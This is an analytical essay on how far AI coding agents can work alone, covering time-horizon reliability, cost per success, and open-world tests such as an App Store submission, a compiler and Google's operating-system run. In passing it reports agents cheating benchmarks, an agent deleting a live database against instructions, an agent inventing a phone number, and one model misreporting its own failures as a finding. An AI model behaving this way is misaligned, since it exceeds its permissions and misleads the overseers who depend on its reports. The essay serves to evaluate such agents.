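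Public activity has kept growing since then. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that a search of GitHub for September 2026 found 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, but notes that such figures do not establish how much more usable software exists. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI and found no reliable jump in commits and no broad decline in code quality. Developers can produce much more even if the average project does not, for instance by spreading their work over more projects, as those in Demirer and colleagues' study did.

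### Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, because agents mostly speed up Narayanan's execute layer and leave people to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. When coding gets faster, more work waits at the next stage. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled, and AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge.

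Demirer and colleagues put a number on this. They estimate how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human work later in the process, using what economists call the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless unless people also do more reviewing and releasing. Above one, enough code could make up for almost any shortage of human work. Their estimate is 0.25. For a simplified process with one stage of coding and one of human work, equally important at the start, this gives:

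Y = (½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code, H is the human work that follows, and Y is the finished software. All three equal 1 before AI. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If AI doubles the code and human work stays the same, Y rises to 1.21. With ten times the code, or even unlimited code, Y rises to 1.26. If the code and human work both double, Y doubles.

People can raise H by using the time they save on coding to do more reviewing. Narayanan's estimate that eliminating coding time would speed up projects by at most 1.5 times already accounts for this. The larger gains come only if AI also does the work in H. The elasticity describes how software teams worked with the tools of 2022 to 2025, so we can't use it to predict whether later agents will take over the reviewing too.

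Trend forecasters can reply that this is already happening, because maintainers' standards are becoming another target for models. METR's reviewers found that newer models fail for less serious reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in the first version of FrontierCode in June 2026, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1. Cognition changed the benchmark in between, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is clear. Lu and colleagues have opened the evaluation to all model developers, hoping to speed up progress.

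The reply is convincing on code quality. Models can learn from graded examples to follow a project's conventions, write useful tests and fix every instance of a bug, and nothing in the evidence suggests that this progress is about to stop. METR's 24-point gap is therefore probably not a permanent correction to apply to benchmark scores.

FrontierCode's evidence is less convincing for the rest of the job. It could grade mergeability only after maintainers had chosen a worthwhile change and spent a week's work writing down what they would accept. A model that meets those criteria has learned a good deal about what maintainers want, but the maintainers still decided that the project needed the change. The criteria also apply to one change at a time, whereas a maintainer may reject a good feature because the project already has too many.

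METR also expects that maintainers may judge code differently as agents write and review more of it. They might become stricter because they are flooded with patches, or they might accept code because an AI reviewer has approved it, which would raise acceptance rates even if the code were no better. The firm with the doubled output has already moved some way toward relying on AI approval, and its reverts show no sign of trouble so far. If that continues for several years, and the code stays easy to change even though few people read it, agents will have taken over part of the work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to keep.

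## How far do reliability and cost limit what agents can do alone?

A firm can stop reading its agents' code only if the agents rarely make serious mistakes. METR's headline time horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, but the same fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate. If the curve's slope is 1, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success becomes 10 hours at 80% and about 24 minutes at 99%.

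### From 50% to 99%

These figures are only illustrative, because real slopes vary. METR publishes horizons at both 50% and 80% success, taken from the same curve, so together they determine its slope. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The previous best at 80% was 20 minutes, from both o3 and Claude Opus 4. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

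For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, these slopes give very different results:

| Slope | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 | 10 hours | 24 minutes |
| 0.81, as for GPT-5 | 7 hours | 9 minutes |
| 0.53, as for Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 hours | 24 seconds |

The last row is approximate. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered its 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. But the table shows that the 80% horizon is known fairly well, while the 99% horizon is extremely uncertain.

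METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. METR explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and time. The result would also be very sensitive to broken tasks. If faulty scoring rejects every correct answer on 2% of the tasks, no agent can score above 98%. The fitted curve would then still produce a 99% horizon, even though no task length meets that threshold.

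Even with perfect tasks, chance would strongly affect the results. An agent whose true success rate is 97% has about a one-in-five chance of failing at most once on 100 tasks, which would make it look at least 99% reliable. A horizon of 24 minutes is also hard to measure precisely, because Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An agent that succeeds on 99% of half-hour tasks would do only slightly better on two-minute ones, so a tiny change in its success rate could move the horizon from one end of that range to the other.

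Trend forecasters can reply that reliability is improving too. The trends in time horizon at 50% and 80% success are very similar, and METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow them. If so, demanding more reliability only delays automation. With a slope of 1 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take two years to grow from 24 minutes to 40 hours. With the slope of Opus 4.6, it would take nearly four years to grow from 24 seconds to 40 hours. Both delays are much longer than the roughly eight months the forecasters allowed for moving from 50% to 80%.

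The larger worry is that horizons at 80% success may be much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with horizons he derived from data OpenAI and Google have published on how their agents perform on work inside the companies. METR hasn't measured all the models involved, so he estimated their benchmark horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the same models, his benchmark estimates at 80% success were 33 times the internal horizon at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 41 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes).

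Naam answers the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. This is the problem of broken tasks again, and it could be severe at the 80% threshold. If more than a fifth of the requests were impossible as written, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. Impossible requests are still realistic work, though, and a good colleague would notice the problem and say so. The ratios of 33 and 41 therefore reflect the limits of both the agents and the requests, but they are too large to dismiss.

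### Why errors don't simply multiply

A common argument against autonomous agents is that long projects need a nearly perfect agent, because the chance of finishing is the product of the success rates at every step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 100-step job 37% of the time and a 1,000-step job almost never.

The calculation treats every error as final, but coding agents run their programs, read the error messages and try again. Suppose an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors. Its rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, so it now finishes the 100-step job 90% of the time and the 1,000-step job 37% of the time. Learning to notice and repair mistakes can therefore increase the length of the jobs an agent can do as much as making a tenth as many mistakes would.

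METR's data don't fit a constant error rate either. METR estimates that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans 137 minutes. If its chance of a fatal error were the same for every minute of human work, it would succeed 80% of the time on 44-minute tasks, but METR found that it reaches 80% only at 25 minutes. On tasks ten times as long as the 137-minute ones, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, whereas METR's fitted curve gives 13%. GPT-5 therefore does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant error rate would predict.

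Near its horizon, GPT-5 solved some tasks every time and others never. A company that knew which tasks an agent always solves could leave it alone with those and keep the rest. To do this, the company would need an agent that behaves the same way each time, or one that can tell when it has probably failed.

### Two years of reliability tests

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents have these properties. Narayanan is one of the authors. They took the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to show how a system fails as well as how often. They split reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

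| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing on repeated attempts? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Faults in its tools; changes in data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
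| Safety | How much harm does it do when it goes wrong? | Keeping to rules; severity of violations |

Outcome consistency is the simplest metric to calculate. For each task, take the share of attempts that succeed, p, and compute (2p − 1)². Then average over all tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent solves it on all five attempts or on none, and 0.36 if the agent solves it on four of the five. Two agents with 80% accuracy can therefore differ in consistency. If the first always solves the same four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest, its consistency is 1. If the second solves every task on four attempts out of five, its consistency is 0.36. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, but a user could soon learn which tasks to give the first agent and would have to check everything the second one did.

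Discrimination measures whether an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Pair every success with every failure, and count the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success:

discrimination = pairs with higher confidence in the success / all pairs

Suppose an agent succeeds on three tasks, with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and fails on two, with confidence of 85% and 50%. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. The success has the higher confidence in four of them, so discrimination is 0.67. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which fifth of its work to check.

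Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require an agent to search the web, handle files and reason in several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, where the agent plays a customer-service representative and can issue refunds or change bookings. They left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

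Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, gave the agent's tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Over the two years, accuracy rose quickly while overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. The individual metrics were very uneven:

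- Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. They tended to pick the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many still did worse when somebody reworded the instructions.
- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.
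- The latest models broke far fewer rules. Serious violations were rare, and the most common fault was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The first and third results are a problem for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Better calibration makes an agent's overall estimate of its failure rate more realistic, but if discrimination doesn't improve, the estimate doesn't help a supervisor find the failures.

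The overall score makes progress look somewhat slower than it was. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, where the newest models improved clearly. Rabanser and colleagues reasonably excluded safety because an average could hide rare disasters. But two ninths of the score depend on whether an agent takes the same route and uses the same resources each time, which many users wouldn't care about if the result were right. Another two ninths come from tool failures and format changes, where most models were already close to the maximum. The low outcome consistency is therefore stronger evidence than the nearly flat trend in the overall score.

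### Does this apply to coding?

Neither benchmark tests software engineering. A coding agent can usually run its program to see whether it works, whereas an agent that refunds the wrong amount may get no sign of the error. Rabanser and colleagues describe the two benchmarks as a narrow slice of what agents do, and they ran each with only one scaffold.

But coding agents are also inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of METR's longest software tasks at least some of the time, but few of them reliably. GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours would give an outcome consistency of roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

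Those are tasks near the limit of what each model could do, where mixed results are most likely. On METR's shortest tasks, where models succeed almost every time, outcome consistency would be close to 1. Greater capability therefore improves reliability on work of a given difficulty, and as horizons grow, the inconsistent results should move to longer tasks. But users tend to give better agents harder work, so they may still see inconsistent results.

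### What retries, tests and reviewers can fix

An unreliable agent can still be useful if something catches its mistakes. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, five attempts will produce at least one correct answer 97% of the time, and a test that rejects every wrong answer can screen out the failures. Many software teams already handle flaky tools this way, and the total cost stays low if each attempt is cheap.

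Retries help less when failures are concentrated in certain tasks. For example, an agent that always solves a third of its tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest has an average success rate of 50%, but retries can never raise it above 67%.

The test also has to reject wrong answers reliably. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also accepts one wrong answer in ten, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. If a harder task cuts that chance to 5%, 66% of the accepted answers are wrong, because the agent produces many more wrong answers for each right one. Maintainers rejected many patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, so this is a realistic concern in software.

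Some mistakes also can't be fixed by trying again. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A company can limit such damage by giving the agent a copy of the data and withholding permission to delete the original. This works well for most programming, but less well for sending an email or paying an invoice.

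The remaining safeguard is human review, which Rabanser and colleagues think explains why coding assistants spread so widely despite their imperfect reliability. They distinguish assistance, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the agent's output is final. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable for automation. Because programmers can review an agent's work, its usefulness to them doesn't show that it is autonomous.

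By the same reasoning, the forecasters' case is strongest for tasks where a program can check the work thoroughly. The agent can retry until its work passes, so it needs no human help even if half its attempts fail. Reliability therefore limits autonomy much less on such tasks than on open-ended ones.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

Retries cost money, and benchmark scores usually don't show how much. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Narayanan and others at Princeton objected that developers could raise an agent's accuracy by having it call a model repeatedly. They proposed judging agents on accuracy and cost together.

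One way to compare agents is to plot each one on a chart of cost against accuracy. An agent is worth considering only if no other agent is both cheaper and at least as accurate. These agents form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy available for each budget. An agent below the frontier may still have a high score, but its users could get at least the same accuracy for less money.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) applied the method on a large scale, running 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or nearly $2 each. Before that, other researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold (the software around the model) on only two of the nine benchmarks, so most published comparisons couldn't show whether a better result came from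 the model or the scaffold.

Price and accuracy were only loosely related. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, OpenAI's small model o4-mini scored 30%, the same as GPT-5, at about a fifth of the cost. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower settings for how long models reason before they act, and the higher setting lowered accuracy in most of those runs. They used models from 2025, and the high setting gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens, or a few thousand words, for reasoning. The result is a reason not to assume that more spending always helps, but it is weak evidence of how today's models perform with many more reasoning tokens.

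The researchers also used a language model to search the agents' logs for behaviour that the scores didn't capture. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, which inflates a score. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would make an agent unusable even if its score were accurate. In one case, the researchers found that a fault in the agent's own set-up had leaked answers to it, and they threw out those results.

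The logs also show caution lowering a score. In AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, agents are instructed not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right answer but didn't submit it because it wasn't sure it had enough information. A benchmark that counts only correct answers penalises this caution, although users would often want it from an agent working alone.

### When is an agent cheaper than a person?

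For an ordinary programming task, the AI itself costs very little. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take people one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, based on METR's public data and list prices. A person paid $150 an hour would cost $150 to $300.

Checking the work costs far more than producing it. Suppose a task would take an engineer 90 minutes, or $225, and she needs 20 minutes to check each attempt by the agent. The average cost of getting a correct result is:

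cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

If each attempt costs $1.29, checking it costs $50 and the agent succeeds half the time, retrying until it succeeds costs $103 on average, less than half the cost of doing the task by hand. If the agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same task, she may do better to try it once and write the code herself when it fails, which costs $164 on average. If she needs an hour to check each attempt, retrying costs $303, which is more than doing the task by hand.

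Cheaper AI hardly changes these results. If the agent were free, the $103 cost would fall only to $100. Raising the agent's success rate from 50% to 90% would cut the cost to $57, and halving the checking time would cut it to $53. When people have to check the work, better reliability saves much more than lower AI prices. AI prices matter most when a program does the checking, because the AI is then most of the cost and a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money.

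In tests by METR, agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as tasks got harder and budgets grew. METR has since proposed measuring where this happens with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement for the same money (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Agents are better value than people only below that budget.

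METR estimated how much work went into the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR considers the figure very uncertain.

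Several models then worked on the problem alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for AI and computing time for experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People working at their usual rate would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

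The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but he thought most of them just changed settings. He admired one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off part of the training shortly before the end.

Lower prices would have a limited effect here. Achieving Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain with human work would have cost about $3,750. If further attempts add nothing to that gain, its expenditure horizon can't exceed about $3,750, even if the AI and computing time are free. To exceed that limit, an agent would have to produce better ideas or gain more from additional attempts.

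The speedrun is only one task, and it is hard for agents because people had already found most of the easy improvements. METR also hadn't tested the stronger models that came out in the summer, such as Claude Opus 5. Still, a program can measure success within minutes, which should suit agents well. If their gains level off even there, quick retries do little to make up for not knowing what to try next.

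## What happens when agents are given a whole piece of real work?

Few jobs come with a score that an agent can check within minutes. More often, someone asks for an app or a research report, the work takes days, and other people then decide whether it is good enough. Since early 2025, researchers have been testing agents on jobs like these, usually one at a time. Kapoor and colleagues call these tests open-world evaluations.

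### Why benchmarks can understate ability

An open-world evaluation typically has these features:

- The agent deals with live services and real users.
- The job would take a person days or weeks, and its steps depend on one another.
- There are only one or a few jobs, so people can look at each closely.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.
- Evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading the logs of what it did.

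No single feature is essential. For example, Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), but Kapoor and colleagues still count the project because it was one long task that people judged in detail.

They think benchmarks can understate what agents can do, partly because of money. Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost nearly $2 each, while the compiler cost about $20,000. One attempt at each of 500 tasks that size would cost $10 million, so benchmark builders mostly set smaller tasks with smaller budgets. One exception is MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents have to recreate large existing programs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a MirrorCode run that cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human intervention.

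Incidental obstacles also lower benchmark scores. An agent may be able to do a task but get stuck on a badly designed button or reach a website's limit on requests. A benchmark counts that as a failure, and nobody can watch hundreds of runs and step in when this happens. With a single run, a person can clear the obstacle and see what the agent does next.

Benchmarks also report averages, which can hide what an agent achieves at its best. An agent that completes a job in one attempt out of 20 scores 5%, which looks like failure, but 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. Anyone who can pay for the attempts and recognise the successful one gets the finished job. Kapoor and colleagues care about the best case because something that works today only with a large budget and some help may soon be cheap and common.

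Their method therefore measures ability better than autonomy. Each time somebody clears an obstacle, the test shows more of what the agent can do, but that person has also done part of the agent's job.

### Getting an app into the App Store

Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 other researchers started a project called CRUX to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first one, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the programming easy so they could test the rest of the job. The agent had to sign the app with Apple's security certificates, publish a privacy policy, prepare screenshots, fill in compliance forms and deal with Apple's reviewers.

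The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. The team spent about eight hours and $50 setting up a virtual Mac, accounts and logging, and did two dry runs that stopped before submission.

In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes and $25 to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and the agent spent about $975 checking on the review, at first every five minutes. Partway through, without being told to, it began handing the checks to subagents (separate instances of the model with less to read) and keeping shorter notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

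The agent made two errors. It forgot where it had stored the credentials for the Apple account and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the ones it already had, but the agent found a different key by itself. The worse error came when Apple's form asked for a phone number and the agent made one up instead of asking. The team noticed only when they reviewed the logs later, and Apple approved the app anyway.

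Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed, because they told the agent that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. A company that wants its agents to work alone would create the same incentive. An agent that asks fewer questions may need less help, or it may be guessing.

People stepped in four more times. For instance, Apple blocks simulated clicks on some security prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. Kapoor and colleagues don't count these interventions against the agent, although they call their treatment of the crash a judgment call. Leaving them out is fair when judging whether the agent can handle Apple's paperwork. All five interventions count when judging autonomy, because an agent with nobody to restart its software would have stopped at the crash. But a crash is much easier to fix than a lack of ability, since another program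 can restart the software.

The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection, which is probably the hardest part of the process. Still, a model from February 2026 got through the forms, accounts and a ten-day wait. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result, because spammers could use the same method to submit thousands of apps.

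### A compiler, a browser and a shop

Programmers have given agents much larger jobs. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler. He built a substantial scaffold for them, and people could intervene during the project. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and passed a large share of the standard tests. The agents struggled to make the compiled programs run fast and to find subtle departures from the rules of C.

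A month earlier, Wilson Lin at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had coordinated hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as they built a web browser. They worked for a week without interruption and wrote over a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites but was far from production-ready.

Some people saw these projects as months of expert work done in days. Others tried the software and complained that the compiler needed extra setup to handle "hello world", the program beginners write first, or that the browser hung on its welcome page. Kapoor and colleagues think the two sides were judging different things. The projects are impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for days on a well-defined task, but less impressive as software for people to use.

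Compilers are also unusually well defined. The rules of C are written down, and the agents had existing tests to work against. Agents get similar help when they rebuild existing software. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Claude to recreate Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, and announced that the new version covered 94% of the original and cost $1,100. Later analyses found security weaknesses and pointed out how much the agent had relied on human-built tests and infrastructure. So these projects are good evidence that agents can keep working for a long time, but weak evidence that they can work out what to build.

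Agents have done worse at jobs that involve more dealing with people. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop, where it set prices, managed stock and served customers. In one version, it lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, false beliefs and excessive discounts. A later version with newer models reportedly made a profit every week, although Wall Street Journal journalists still talked the agent into giving everything away. The agents improved quickly at ordinary shopkeeping, but customers who set out to manipulate them could still ruin the business.

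### An operating system for $916.92

In May, when Google (2026) launched a new version of Antigravity, its software for working with coding agents, it claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. It said the system could run FreeDoom, a free version of the 1990s video game Doom. The agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a relatively cheap model, and the job took 93 subagents and 15,314 calls to the model.

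The agents had separate roles. An orchestrator divided up the work, workers wrote the code, reviewers and a critic tested it, and an auditor looked for faked results. A scheduled check restarted any agent that got stuck. Google acknowledged that the system lacked many normal features, including support for calculations with decimals, and that the code was not as good as an experienced developer's.

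Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined the announcement within days. They found much of the evidence missing:

| Issue | Google's account | The Princeton group's examination |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A single prompt | Prompts ran to "many thousands of lines", and Google did not publish them |
| Human help | No guidance or corrections during the final run | Google did not define this, or say whether anyone restarted, approved or fixed anything |
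| Attempts | An earlier run in which the agents cheated | No count of the attempts before one succeeded |
| Copying | Similar systems are public, so copying was a concern | No comparison with existing code |
| Proof | A description and a short video | No code or logs for outsiders to check |
| Cost | $916.92 at list prices, for 2.6 billion tokens | Useful figures that many similar projects leave out |

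Their first objection is partly wrong. They treat the thousands of lines as the "single prompt", but Google mentions those lines when it explains how it organised the whole team of agents. The request for an operating system may have been short. But people still wrote the other instructions, and it matters whether those were general or written with operating systems in mind.

Google answers that the same approach also reproduced a small version of AlphaZero and built a photo editor and a messaging app. It has released the set-up to paying subscribers, who can try it on other jobs. This makes it less likely that the instructions work only for operating systems, though the published evidence is thin. Google described the AlphaZero project and showed a video of the finished app, but only briefly mentioned the photo editor and messaging app.

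The objection about human help is stronger. Google's engineers say the first complete build finished suspiciously fast, and they then discovered that the agents had been reading conversations from earlier runs. They added safeguards and started again. If the leak had saved the agents less time, the engineers might have missed it, and Google would have announced a result that relied on earlier runs. The price also seems to cover only the tokens used in the successful run, not the earlier runs or the engineers' work on the instructions.

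Rabanser and colleagues still conclude that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The compiler and the browser are better evidence of this than Google's run, because people outside the companies could at least try the finished software.

### What can a single run show?

One documented success shows that agents can do a task, but it is very weak evidence of how often they would succeed. An agent with a 5% success rate could still succeed on its first attempt, so a single success can't rule out even a rate that low with much confidence.

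The result is even weaker evidence if the developers tried several times and published only the best attempt. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and companies advertising their models have an obvious reason to publish only the successes. A single failure is also weak evidence, since it may be due to bad luck or a badly built scaffold. If two models each attempt a job once, chance may explain the difference in their results.

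When researchers repeat a test a year later, other people may have posted solutions to the same task online. A newer model with internet access can then do better just by finding them.

Undisclosed human help is a more serious problem for a claim about autonomy than any of these, because it makes an agent look more autonomous than it is. Hidden retries make an agent look more reliable than it is, and copied code makes it look more original.

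Evaluators also can't judge how much a person helped by how long the help took. Suppose an agent working on a ten-day project picks an unworkable design on the second day, and a programmer takes ten seconds to write a sentence telling it to choose another. Without that sentence, there would be no product. Restarting a crashed program also takes ten seconds but requires no understanding of the project. Each counts as one intervention, so evaluators have to say what each person did and why.

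An experiment by the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators shows how much human guidance can affect an agent's results. They asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train a transformer to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and submitted solutions that gamed the task. With a person guiding it, Claude Code succeeded, and the trained transformer could solve multi-step calculations that were not in its training data. If the researchers had reported this success without mentioning the guidance or the earlier failures, readers would have credited Claude Code with research judgment that came from a person.

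Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in, and publishing the logs so others can check them. They did both for the app. Nearly all the earlier projects they surveyed lacked a clear statement of what they measured, a record of interventions, public logs or a report of cost alongside ability.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own jobs

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by setting several jobs and giving no help, as Epoch AI has done with its own work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how Epoch researcher Anson Ho began in February 2026 by trying to hand over some of his regular tasks. Agents had to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model, write an article in Epoch's style, and move another article from Google Docs to two websites. They failed all three tasks, though Ho predicted they would manage them by the end of the decade.

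Epoch ran a larger test in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks based on the work of Epoch's staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

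Epoch graded the results against lists of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both averaging 65%. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the items the models missed may be the hardest.

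In a pilot experiment testing other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed that the main conclusion was wrong. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer made a simple one.

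In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers a November test that included newer models, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. With as few tasks as in October, a few lucky results could produce a 17-point gap, but one could not.

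Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The employee standard is demanding enough that work can fall short of it and still match what a paid outsider delivers. Human employees also get to revise a first draft after receiving comments, and the models did not. The results show that Epoch could not leave these tasks to a model, though the models' work may still have been useful.

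Anthropic's best score did rise from 65% to 82% between the two rounds. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen to more tasks as models reach the full standard. "None met the standard" is therefore a slightly harsh summary, because the test will always consist of tasks models can't do if Epoch removes each one they master.

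The remaining failures were mostly matters of judgment. Hong found that models in the November research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference is unlikely to revise a weak report, and producing several versions won't help much if the agent also chooses which one to submit.

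## Can agents do open-ended research?

Research depends heavily on the kind of judgment that models lacked in Epoch's tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days on each of two research questions. It rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results, but the researchers who had set the questions rejected both papers. Two months later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the central open problems in theoretical computer science. A computer can verify a proof but can't settle whether a paper answers its question well.

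### What a program can check, a lab can train

Benchmarks cover a narrow part of research because a program has to score them. Developers train models on the same sort of task, so benchmarks probably sample the work where progress is fastest. A narrow sample wouldn't distort the trend if models were improving equally fast at everything.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug 1,000 times and 40 of its fixes pass the tests. Running the tests identifies those 40 within minutes and at almost no cost, and the developer can repeat this with thousands of other bugs. But if the task is to choose a research direction, a lab may need months to find out whether a single choice was good,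 and a good choice can still fail through bad luck.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability that seemed to begin with the first reasoning models in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar split inside AI companies. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker when a task called for strategic judgment.

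The pattern is harder to find within a single benchmark. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a post on LessWrong, tested explanations of this kind on METR's data and found little or no support for them. The post attributes this mostly to limitations in the data and the method. That is plausible, because METR built its original suite from tasks that a program can score, so the suite can't show much about other work.

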